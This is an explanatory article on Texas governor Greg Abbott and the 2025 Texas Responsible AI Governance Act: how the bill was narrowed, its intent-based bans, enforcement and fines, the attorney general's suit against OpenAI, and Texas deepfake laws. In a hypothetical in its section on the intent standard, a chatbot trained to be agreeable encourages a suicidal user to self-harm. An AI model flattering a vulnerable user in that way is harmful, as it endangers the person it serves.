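# Greg Abbott and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act

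## Greg Abbott and how the Texas AI bill was narrowed

Greg Abbott, a Republican, is the outgoing governor of Texas. On 22 June 2025 he signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which forbids building or using AI for certain harmful purposes and restricts how government agencies use it. The law passed as House Bill 149 (HB 149) and took effect on 1 January 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted Texas as the fourth state with an AI law that applies across industries, after California, Colorado and Utah. The evidence for Abbott's own views on AI is this law, the other AI laws he signed, and the orders and statements he issued on his own authority.

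Abbott was a trial judge in Houston in the early 1990s before Governor George W. Bush appointed him to the Texas Supreme Court, where he sat from 1996 to 2001. Voters elected him attorney general in 2002, and he sued the Obama administration about thirty times during his twelve years in that post. He became governor in January 2015 and won two more terms, but lost the election of 3 November 2026 to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027.

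### What a governor's acts can show

A Texas governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. A veto is the best evidence of what a governor thinks, because the state constitution requires him to state his objections. A signature is weaker evidence because he doesn't have to explain it. It may mean that he liked the bill, or only that he saw no reason to fight the legislators who passed it. A governor who lets a bill become law unsigned is usually distancing himself from it.

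Executive orders and instructions to state agencies reveal more about Abbott himself, since he chooses the subject and the wording. Appointments are indirect evidence because the governor fills the seats on many state boards, but his appointees make their own decisions. Some powerful officials do not answer to him at all, including the attorney general, who enforces TRAIGA and is elected separately.

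The bill Abbott signed in 2025 was very different from the one first debated in Texas.

### HB 1709, the first version

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Southlake, filed the first bill, HB 1709, on 23 December 2024. He had served in an informal multistate working group on AI policy with the Connecticut Democrat James Maroney, and he wanted to write what he called "a red state model", according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025).

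The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* placed most of its duties on people who made, distributed or used "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material or legal effect on a person's access to, or terms for, something in thirteen listed fields. These included jobs, credit, housing, insurance, health care, parole and voting. A system was a substantial factor only if its output was considered in the decision, was likely to change the result, and weighed more than any other single factor. A credit-scoring model that weighed less than the loan officer's judgment, for example, would not have counted.

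Developers, distributors and deployers (businesses that use a system) had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of unlawful discrimination. A developer had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits, measured performance, training data and discrimination risks. A deployer had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial change, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the system. Consumers had to be told that they were dealing with AI, what decision it might make about them and what factors it would consider. They could appeal a harmful decision and demand an explanation.

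The attorney general would have enforced these rules. A business would have had 30 days to fix a violation before facing fines of $50,000 to $100,000 for an ordinary breach and up to $200,000 for a prohibited use. Small businesses would have been exempt.

HB 1709 would also have given the governor's office a larger role in AI than it now has. Capriglione's bill would have put a new ten-member AI council there, with four members appointed by Abbott, and let it adopt rules, including standards for ethical AI development. Under the act Abbott signed, the council is part of the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, and has no power to issue binding rules.

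### The Colorado and European models

Press accounts disagree about where HB 1709 came from. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) traced it to the European Union's AI Act, while Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* traced it to Colorado's. The bill's text supports both accounts. Its duties of care and impact assessments resemble those in the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination in eight fields; Capriglione's bill added five more. Its outright bans resemble those in the European act, which prohibits a few practices and puts graded duties on the rest. The ban on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" repeats the European wording.

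Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act on 14 May 2026, before any of it had applied to anyone, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reported. The new statute is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Businesses are still disputing the details. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules before anyone has to follow them. In Europe, the AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and its bans have applied since February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Texas, which dropped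 the high-risk model, will have had its own law in force for a full year when Colorado's replacement takes effect.

### Who objected, and why Capriglione started again

The influential opposition to the bill came from the right. Before the session opened, 24 signatories from free-market groups, including Americans for Tax Reform and Americans for Prosperity, wrote to legislators about a draft. In their letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, they argued that compliance costs would weigh most on small firms, which would help large technology companies, and that the draft gave too little protection to open-source projects. They noted that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had voiced doubts about his state's law as soon as it passed, and they recommended Utah's lighter rules. In January 2025, Bloomberg Government's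 opinion piece *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* argued that HB 1709 would be the strictest state AI law in the country.

Capriglione abandoned it and filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025. Pluribus News attributed the change to criticism from business and free-market groups. An advocates' account, *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, gave more weight to Donald Trump's return to the White House in January, after which the technology lobby pushed harder against all AI rules and Republican legislators became less keen on the bill. These explanations are compatible, but two others don't fit the timing well. One is Virginia governor Glenn Youngkin's veto of a similar bill that spring. Czerniawski (2025) cited the veto in testimony for Americans for Prosperity on 26 March, but HB 149 was already before the committee by then. The other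 came from Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, who suggested to IAPP that Texas may have scaled the law back to placate Congress, which was considering a ban on state AI rules. Capriglione told IAPP that he had filed the bill and done most of the work before Congress raised the idea.

### What changed in HB 149

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as filed in March, kept the earlier bill's title, the council, the attorney general's complaint website, the override of city AI rules, and a "regulatory sandbox" in which approved firms could test products for up to 36 months with some rules waived. It dropped the high-risk category, and with it nearly every duty businesses would have had to carry out in advance.

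| | HB 1709 (December 2024) | HB 149 as filed (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly those handling high-risk systems; small businesses exempt | Those handling any AI system, small businesses included |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on intentional discrimination only |
| Advance paperwork | Developer reports, yearly impact assessments, risk policies | None |
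| Notice to consumers | From businesses, covering eight items | From government agencies, that they are using AI |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fine for an ordinary uncured violation | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |

The biggest change concerns discrimination. A company could have violated HB 1709 through carelessness, but HB 149 requires the state to show that the company intended to discriminate. A disparate impact (a worse result for a protected group, intended or not) is not enough by itself. Biased hiring and lending models usually get their bias from their data rather than from anyone's intent, so HB 149 does not cover most of the cases that worried Colorado's legislators.

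Capriglione's March text also added a ban on online platforms using AI to block, demonetize or otherwise penalize users for political speech. A House committee then exempted speech that broke a platform's terms of service, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. Because platforms write their own terms, the exemption left little of the ban. By the time the House voted, the bill had replaced the ban with a general prohibition on AI built with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights. It had also dropped the consumer's right to appeal an AI decision, which the March rewrite had kept, and it now expressly ruled out private lawsuits.

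The Senate broadened some parts of the bill and narrowed others. Senators replaced a definition of AI tied to machine learning with one covering any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. They required health care providers to tell patients about AI by the date of treatment, where the House had let providers put the notice in a waiver form. But they also exempted public universities and hospital districts from the rules for government, treated banks that obey banking law as complying with the discrimination section, and dropped the requirement that companies tell the person who complained that they had fixed a violation. Sandbox applicants would now need approval from the agency that regulates their industry as well as from DIR.

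Capriglione says Colorado set out to regulate high-risk uses of AI, whereas Texas set out to prevent and respond to harm from its misuse. "We didn't want to be overburdensome," he told IAPP. The distinction is fair, but he overstated how much the narrowed Texas law covers. To show how penalties could add up, he imagined an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners, making the insurer liable for each denial. Wrongful denials alone would not break the law he wrote, because the state would have to prove a forbidden intent. The discrimination section also exempts insurers that are already subject to insurance law on unfair discrimination.

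### The votes and the call for a veto

The House passed HB 149 on 23 April 2025 by 146 votes to 3. The Senate passed its amended version on 23 May by 31 to 0, and the House accepted the amendments on 30 May by 121 to 17.

Free-market groups outside the legislature were not satisfied. In March, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had written that the new bill "sheds the most heavy-handed elements" of the old one, a remark that appears in the institute's *Virginia Gov. Vetoes AI Bias Bill, Citing Industry Impact*. When the bill passed, Thierer told Pluribus News that it was improved but still "excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech", that such questions belonged to the federal government, and that he expected a court challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reported that R Street and like-minded groups then urged Abbott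 to veto the bill, arguing that it would hold back the technology. The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked him to sign it.

Consumer advocates had nearly the opposite complaint. Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, told The Texas Tribune that he liked the bill's attention to real harms, but that laws like it need private lawsuits to be effective.

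Legislators could not have overridden a veto of HB 149. They had far more than the two-thirds majorities required, but the session ended on 2 June, the day the bill went to Abbott, and he had until 22 June to act. Only the governor can call Texas legislators back between regular sessions, and he chooses what they may take up. The groups asking for a veto were also ones a Republican governor might be expected to heed, which gives his signature somewhat more weight than most. He signed on the last possible day, when the bill would have become law even if he had done nothing.

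### The signing message

Abbott attached a five-sentence message, which appears at the front of the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025). He began by noting that legislators had spent much of the session on bills that "help implement the use of artificial intelligence". The rest of the message concerns Congress, which was working on a budget bill with a moratorium that would stop states from enforcing AI rules for ten years. A state that ignored the moratorium might lose federal money. He gave only one reason for signing, writing, "Because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say, I am signing". He added that if Congress did bar state enforcement, agencies were to "take action necessary to ensure federal funding will not be compromised".

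This is an odd reason to sign the bill. Uncertainty about federal law was an equally good reason to veto it, and R Street was making roughly that argument. Abbott did not mention discrimination, self-harm, children, the sandbox or any other part of the act, and he did not claim that Texas needed it. The most natural reading is that he saw little harm in signing a law that Congress might soon block.

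His handling of another bill at the same deadline makes the silence more noticeable. Abbott (2025), in *Governor Abbott Vetoes Senate Bill 3 (89R)*, rejected restrictions on hemp products because they "would never go into effect because of valid constitutional challenges". He weighed the merits of that bill, called it well-intentioned and set out what he wanted instead. The comparison is imperfect, since only a veto requires reasons. The hemp veto still shows that the prospect of a law being blocked could lead him to veto a bill when he wanted a different law, though it did not lead him to veto HB 149.

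The instruction to agencies also had limited reach. Abbott could expect DIR and the licensing agencies to follow it, but he could not order the attorney general, who holds nearly all the power to enforce the act, to do so. It was a mild response to a proposal to override Texas law, given that Abbott had made his name suing the federal government. He took no position on whether the moratorium was a good idea, but Capriglione told IAPP that it was too vague, might even stop cities from approving data centers, and would produce "thousands of court cases".

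### What became of the moratorium

In May, the US House passed an outright ban on enforcing state AI laws. By the time Abbott wrote, Ted Cruz of Texas had rewritten it in the Senate as a condition on money from a federal broadband program, from which Texas had an allocation of $3.3 billion, according to GovTech's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium*. Abbott's message combined the two versions, describing a prohibition that carried a loss of funds.

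On 1 July 2025, nine days after Abbott signed the act, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision from the budget bill, so his instruction was not triggered. That autumn, supporters of overriding state AI laws with federal law tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and called for a draft bill that would let Congress override state laws. He criticized Colorado's discrimination law by name in the order. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and TRAIGA took effect three weeks later. In November 2026, Colorado and California were still preparing to bring their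 own rules on automated decisions into force on 1 January 2027, which a general federal ban of the kind Abbott had planned for would have prevented.

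## What the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act says and how it is enforced

TRAIGA applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. Some of its rules bind everyone in that group, and others bind only government bodies or health care providers.

### Rules that bind everyone

Five bans apply to companies and individuals as well as public bodies. In the Texas Legislature's final text, all five depend on the intent of the people behind the system, but the wording varies.

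| Forbidden system | What the state must prove |
|---|---|
| One that incites or encourages self-harm, violence or crime | The developer or deployer "intentionally aims" at this |
| One that discriminates against a protected class | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| One that impairs rights under the US Constitution | That this was the "sole intent" |
| One that produces or distributes child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes | That this was the "sole intent" |
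| One that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child | That the developer or distributor acted intentionally |

"Sole intent" is the hardest of these to prove, because any second purpose defeats it. The seller of an app that undresses people in photographs could say it also meant to offer an ordinary photo editor. Private companies could rarely break the ban on impairing constitutional rights in any case, because most of those rights limit only the government and the act expressly creates no new ones.

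The discrimination ban covers only discrimination that state or federal law already forbids. It adds fines and a new enforcer, and it also applies to software developers, who are often not the employers or landlords that civil rights law regulates. Insurers and banks have exemptions, and so do companies that develop AI systems for insurers.

### Rules for government and health care

A government agency must tell consumers, before or during the interaction, that they are dealing with AI, even if this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but the agency may put it behind a link.

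Public and private health care providers must give patients the same notice, though in an emergency it can come after treatment has begun. But the notice is about *interacting* with AI, which fits a chatbot that asks about symptoms better than software that reads a scan the patient never sees.

Government bodies may not use AI to give people a social score based on their behavior or personal characteristics if the score could lead to unfair treatment. Treatment is unfair under the act if it is out of proportion to the behavior, is unrelated to the setting in which the behavior occurred, or infringes a legal right. A city would probably break this rule if it ranked residents by their online posts and used the ranking to decide who got a permit.

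The limits on biometric identification are weaker. A government body may not use AI to identify a particular person from biometric data, such as a fingerprint or voiceprint, or from images gathered from public sources without consent, but the ban applies only if gathering the material would infringe a right the person already has. The definition of biometric data also excludes photographs, recordings and anything derived from them, so a police department that matched faces from its own cameras would seem to fall outside the ban.

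### Biometric consent and city rules

TRAIGA also changed an older Texas law that requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier, such as a voiceprint or face geometry, for commercial use. A company can no longer treat a picture on the internet as consent unless the person in it made it public, so a photograph posted by a friend doesn't count.

AI developers gained more from the changes than they lost. The older law no longer covers biometric identifiers used to train or build AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. It also exempts AI made for security or for fighting fraud. A company that later puts its training data to another commercial use is again subject to the law and its penalties, which can be large. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) notes that Meta agreed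 in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had used facial recognition without consent.

TRAIGA overrides city and county AI rules, with no exception for the rules a city makes for its own departments. Read literally, the law would stop a city council from restricting its police department's use of AI.

### The intent standard in three cases

An employer does not violate TRAIGA by using a hiring tool that has learned from past decisions and rejects older applicants more often, if nobody intended that result. The disparate impact can support a case, but the state also needs other evidence of intent, such as an email in which a manager chose the tool because it screened out older people. The act leaves open whether an employer who discovers the disparity and keeps using the tool has intended it. Federal age-discrimination law still applies and can cover some unintended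 effects.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to self-harm because its developer trained it to be agreeable. The developer was aiming to please users, so it has not broken the ban on inciting self-harm, however careless it was. The state would have a better argument if the developer had seen many such conversations and changed nothing. Even then, the law's phrase "intentionally aims" suggests that knowing about the harm is not enough.

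In the third case, someone uses a general image model to make a sexual deepfake of a colleague. The model's developer hasn't violated TRAIGA, because a model with many lawful uses was not made with the sole intent of producing deepfakes. A separate defense also protects a company when another person misuses its system. The user hasn't violated TRAIGA either, because it restricts developing and distributing such systems rather than making a picture with one. Texas's criminal law on deepfakes covers the picture. TRAIGA would cover an app built only to make such images.

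### The arguments over intent

The main argument for the intent standard is that it gives developers certainty. A developer knows its own purposes but cannot foresee everything a general-purpose model will produce or how every customer will use it. Under a duty of care, it might learn only in court whether its precautions were good enough, and a small company can less easily afford the litigation. An intent standard also lets a company test its product for bias without becoming liable merely because it found some. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, called the act "business friendly".

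Critics can answer that intent is hard to prove, since the evidence is mostly in a company's own emails and design documents. The deeper problem is that most harm from AI is unintended, and an intent standard excludes it. Legislators knew about this kind of harm, since the Texas Legislature's bill analysis justified the act by pointing to systems that may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make bad decisions about consumers.

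Parts of the act read as if it imposed a duty of reasonable care. One of its stated purposes is to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", which is typical wording for such a duty. Another clause presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires it. Both passages look like leftovers from HB 1709, which did require reasonable care.

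On balance, the critics have the stronger case. The act does provide certainty, but it does so by leaving out the most common harms. Legislators could have kept much of that certainty while penalizing companies that knew their systems were hurting people and did nothing.

### From complaint to lawsuit

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA. Enforcement normally starts when a consumer files a complaint through his website. He may then issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. He can ask about the system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. For most of these, the company has to give only a "high-level description", though he can also demand other documents he reasonably needs.

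The act's definition of "consumer" excludes anyone acting in an employment context, so an older applicant rejected by a hiring tool may not be able to file the complaint that opens an investigation.

If the attorney general concludes that someone has violated the act, he must notify them in writing, name the provisions involved and wait 60 days before suing. The recipient of the notice can avoid the lawsuit by fixing the problem within those 60 days, sending him a written statement with evidence of the fix, and changing internal policies to prevent a repeat.

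A company taken to court has several defenses. It is not liable if another person used its system in a forbidden way. Taken literally, this would protect a developer even if it had hoped its customer would use the system that way, although a court might well read the defense more narrowly. A company is also not liable for a violation that it discovered through outside feedback, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

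A company can also use the defense if it finds the violation through an internal review, but only if it substantially complies with a recognized risk framework. The act names the generative AI profile published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Following the framework is not enough on its own, because the company must also have found the violation itself. Oddly, the defense does not expressly require the company to have fixed the violation.

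The attorney general cannot seek fines over a system that nobody has deployed, but he can still ask a court for an injunction.

### What a violation costs

The fines depend on whether a court finds the violation curable, a term that TRAIGA doesn't define. A company that fails to cure a curable violation, or breaches the written statement it gave the attorney general, faces a fine of $10,000 to $12,000. The fine is $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable violation and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

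Suppose a company commits one uncurable violation that continues for 30 days. The fine for the violation itself is $80,000 to $200,000, and the daily fines total $60,000 to $1.2 million. If a court can impose both, the combined fine is $140,000 to $1.4 million.

The act is unclear on whether the three kinds of fine are added together. The word "and" joins them, which favors adding, but all three follow the phrase "a civil penalty in an amount of", which could mean that the court applies whichever one fits. It is also unclear whether days within the cure period count toward the daily fine.

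How violations are counted matters even more. Capriglione's example of an insurer that wrongly denied 5,000 claims assumed one violation per person. At the lowest rate for curable violations, $10,000 each, the insurer would owe $50 million. If violations were counted per AI system, it would owe $10,000 for a single system.

If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further penalties, the agency that licenses the offender can suspend or revoke the license and impose a fine of up to $100,000.

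### The sandbox and the council

TRAIGA's regulatory sandbox lets a company test an AI system without a license or registration that Texas would otherwise require. An applicant must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would limit any harm. The applicant must prove that it complies with federal AI law. The Texas Department of Information Resources can extend a test beyond the usual 36 months for good cause. Participants report every quarter on the system's performance, its risks and what users think of it.

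During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish a participant for breaking a rule that the program has waived. But DIR cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans and disclosure duties. The sandbox is therefore most useful in licensed fields such as medicine and finance, and of little use to a company whose product needs no license. Ogletree, an employment law firm, also pointed out the administrative burden of taking part.

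The governor's main continuing role under the act is to appoint three of the seven members of the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council and choose its chair. The lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two members each. The council looks for laws that hold back AI development and for signs that technology companies have undue influence over regulation or use AI to censor people. It also advises the legislature and trains state and local officials. The council cannot make rules, so a governor can use his appointments to influence only the advice Texas gets about AI.

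### What existed by late 2026

The council was slow to form. In the summer of 2026, DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, told the agency's board that appointments were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. Abbott had filled seats on a different body before TRAIGA took effect, as the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) announced on 6 November 2025. This suggests that the council was not a priority for him, though the lieutenant governor and the speaker also had seats to fill. Gina Hinojosa will fill any of the governor's seats that are still empty when she takes office.

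No participants in TRAIGA's sandbox for private companies are publicly known. DIR is supposed to consult the council when it sets up the sandbox, so the vacancies may have delayed that too. A lack of funding may also have contributed, since the act excuses state agencies from any duty the legislature has not specifically funded. The sandbox that DIR opened to six state agencies in 2026 is a separate government program created by another law.

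The disclosure rule has had a more visible effect. DIR published a standard notice called AI System Facts for agencies to display wherever the public uses their AI systems, and Sauerhoff said it meets TRAIGA's requirements. GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reported that agencies do not have to send completed notices to DIR for review.

The attorney general had until 1 September 2026, eight months after the bans took effect, to open the complaint page. TRAIGA's investigative demands depend on complaints made through that page. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, and no enforcement action under the act is publicly known.

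### Texas v. OpenAI

Ken Paxton, the outgoing attorney general, has used laws other than TRAIGA against technology companies, mainly the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer-protection statute. Before TRAIGA took effect, he investigated whether chatbot companies were misleading children into thinking they were getting real therapy, as Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children* described. Within a few days in May 2026, he sued Netflix and Meta under the DTPA and opened an investigation into Meta's AI glasses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

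On 23 October 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), neither of the petition's two counts is under TRAIGA. One, under the DTPA, alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and failed to warn users of the dangers. The other, under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, concerns missing age checks and parental controls.

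Paxton is seeking up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation and a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. He also wants the court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models to Texans until an independent evaluator approves them, which goes far beyond anything in TRAIGA. OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve its safeguards and wants rules that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

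When Paxton sued OpenAI, he was the Republican nominee for the US Senate, and Elon Musk, whose AI products compete with OpenAI's, was helping to fund his campaign. Klibanoff pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, a chatbot that critics had faulted for letting users make pornographic deepfakes.

Paxton had clear reasons to prefer the DTPA. Under TRAIGA, he would have to prove that OpenAI intended to encourage suicide or violence, and give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Under the DTPA, he can focus on what OpenAI told the public. Bracewell and Syed (2026) explained in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that his office reads the statute as covering deceptive statements even if no consumer relied on them or suffered harm. Timing may also have mattered, since some of the incidents in the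 petition date from 2025, before TRAIGA was in force. Still, Paxton did not use the state's new AI law in a lawsuit about a chatbot that allegedly promotes self-harm, the kind of case in which one would expect Texas to use it.

Nathan Johnson, the Democrat who won the race for Texas attorney general, will take over both the lawsuit and the enforcement of TRAIGA in January 2027 (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). He was a state senator when the Senate passed HB 149 unanimously. He could pursue OpenAI under TRAIGA for its conduct since January 2026, but he would face the same notice period and need to prove intent.

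## Other AI laws Abbott signed: deepfakes and government use

Abbott signed his first deepfake law six years before TRAIGA. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with software to show something that never happened. Abbott later signed laws on sexual deepfakes and on how Texas agencies use AI. Some of these laws are stricter than TRAIGA.

### Election deepfakes

Abbott signed SB 751 on 14 June 2019, according to LegiScan's *TX SB751*. Texas was the first state to pass a law on deepfakes in elections, according to TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024). Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019), it is a crime to create a deepfake video and cause it to be published within 30 days of an election, with intent to deceive viewers and to either injure a candidate or influence the result. The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail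 and a fine of up to $4,000.

Suppose a campaign consultant fabricates a video of a candidate taking a bribe and wants voters to believe it. Under SB 751, posting it 20 days before the election is a crime, but posting it 40 days before probably isn't, even if it does as much damage. A prosecutor could argue that the consultant was still distributing the video when the 30-day period began because it remained online, but the law is unclear on that point. A stranger who reposts the video 20 days before the election commits no offense, because the law applies only to someone who also created it. SB 751 doesn't cover fake audio recordings.

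Representative Mary González of El Paso tried to close two of these gaps in 2025 with bills in the Texas Legislature. *H.B. No. 401* would have removed the 30-day limit, and *H.B. No. 556* would have added images and audio. The law firm Jackson Walker's overview, *Texas 89th Legislature*, lists neither among that session's AI laws.

The objection to SB 751 is that it makes political speech a crime, and the US Constitution protects much false political speech. In 2023, in *Ex parte Stafford*, a Texas appeals court struck down another offense in the same section of the Election Code, which covers campaign messages that misstate their source. The state's highest criminal court agreed that August to review the decision, according to TCPAWorld. The ruling did not affect the deepfake offense, but both provisions punish speech intended to influence an election, so a defendant could make a similar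 argument against SB 751. No prosecution under SB 751 is publicly known.

In a statement published with the Texas Legislature's analysis of SB 751, the bill's sponsor accepted that a ban on all deepfakes would probably be unconstitutional and proposed a narrow one for elections. The 30-day limit helps justify the ban, because voters have little time to learn that a video released just before an election is fake. The law also requires intent to deceive, which protects obvious parody. The ban is harder to justify for trivial fabrications. A convincing fake of a candidate tripping on a stage doesn't accuse the candidate of anything, but it would be a crime if its creator hoped it would lose the candidate votes.

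A 2025 bill, HB 366, took the milder approach of requiring labels on political ads that contained faked material. Dade Phelan, a former House speaker who had faced many attack ads in 2024, wrote it so that voters would know when they were seeing such material, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. It would have covered candidates, officeholders and political committees that spent more than $100 on advertising, and made leaving off the label a Class A misdemeanor. Representative Andy Hopper, a fellow Republican, objected that government should not act as "a nanny state police force", and other conservatives warned that people could go to jail over memes, according to KRGV, a Texas television station. Phelan answered that campaigns already have to disclose who paid for an ad, according to Route Fifty's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025). The House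 passed the bill by 102 votes to 40, but the Senate did not act on it before the session ended on 2 June, so it never reached Abbott, as BillTrack50's *TX HB366* shows.

### Sexual deepfakes

Abbott signed SB 1361, the state's first law on sexual deepfakes, on 2 June 2023, according to Plural's *SB 1361*. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1361* (2023) made it a crime to knowingly produce or electronically distribute, without a person's consent, a deepfake video showing them naked or in a sexual act. The law did not cover still images, and its definition of a deepfake required intent to deceive, so someone who labeled a video as fake could argue that it did not apply.

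Abbott signed SB 441, which rewrote the offense, on 20 June 2025, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441* contains the terms.

| | SB 1361 (2023) | SB 441 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Video | Photographs, video and other visual recordings |
| What makes it a deepfake | The creator meant to deceive | A reasonable person could not tell it from the real thing |
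| Consent | Any effective consent | A signed agreement in plain language |
| A label saying it is fake | Could undermine the charge | No defense |
| Threatening to make or send one | Not covered | Class B misdemeanor if meant to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate; Class A for repeat offenders or if the target is under 18 |
| Penalty for making or sending one | Class A misdemeanor | The same, but a third-degree felony for repeat offenders or if the person shown is under 18 |

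SB 441 also lets victims sue a person who made or shared the material intending to harm them for damages. A website is liable if it fails to take the material down within 72 hours of the victim's request. The owner of a "nudification" app, one designed and marketed mainly to undress people in pictures, is liable if the owner knew or recklessly disregarded that the person shown had not consented. Victims can use a pseudonym in court and generally have ten years to sue.

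These rules make SB 441 much tougher on companies than TRAIGA, which Abbott signed two days later. Victims cannot sue under TRAIGA, and the seller of an undressing app who avoided liability under TRAIGA's "sole intent" test could still face liability under SB 441. SB 441 also encourages developers to take precautions by giving them a defense to criminal charges if they prohibited such images in their terms of use and took technical steps to block them.

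Abbott signed a related law, HB 581, on the same day as SB 441, according to BillSponsor's *Texas House Bill 581*. It applies to companies whose public tools can make sexual images of recognizable people. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581* requires these companies to check that users are adults, and that anyone whose face and body they use as a source is an adult who has consented. The state does not have to prove intent. A company that skips the checks on users faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access to sexual material as a result. The law sets no clear amount for using an adult's image without consent. Companies that prohibit such images and take steps to prevent them are exempt.

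Public Citizen, a consumer group, called HB 581 the first US law to hold the operator of such a tool liable. HB 581 extends a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. The US Supreme Court upheld that earlier law a week after Abbott signed HB 581. Jackson Walker's overview lists two more 2025 laws on related subjects, HB 3133 on removing deepfakes from social media and HB 783 on impersonating people online.

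### AI-made sexual images of children

HB 2700 addressed child sexual abuse material made with AI, which existing offenses might not have covered, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. No witness opposed the bill. The Legislature's final text extended three existing offenses to images made with AI or other software from a picture of a real, recognizable child. The offenses' penalties and required states of mind did not change. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) shows that the bill became law on 12 June 2023. Abbott almost certainly signed it, because unsigned bills would not have become law until six days later.

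SB 20, which took effect on 1 September 2025, covers images of wholly invented children, which HB 2700 did not. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20* makes it a crime to knowingly possess, promote, or access with intent to view, obscene material that appears to show a child in a sexual act, including cartoons and AI images. The restriction to obscene material matters because in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that was not limited in this way.

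SB 20 also makes it a crime to use a real child's picture with the intent to train an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material, even if the model never produces any. Either offense is a state jail felony, which carries six months to two years in jail, and repeat offenders face a higher grade of felony. No one in either chamber voted against the bill.

Police have begun to enforce the laws on AI-made images of children. Ned Barnett, a criminal defense lawyer, mentions a recent case in Houston, though on a page that advertises legal services.

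### The AI Advisory Council of 2023

On 12 June 2023, Abbott signed HB 2060, the first of these laws on the state's own use of AI. It created a temporary Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to study the systems state agencies were using. TRAIGA created a separate, permanent council two years later.

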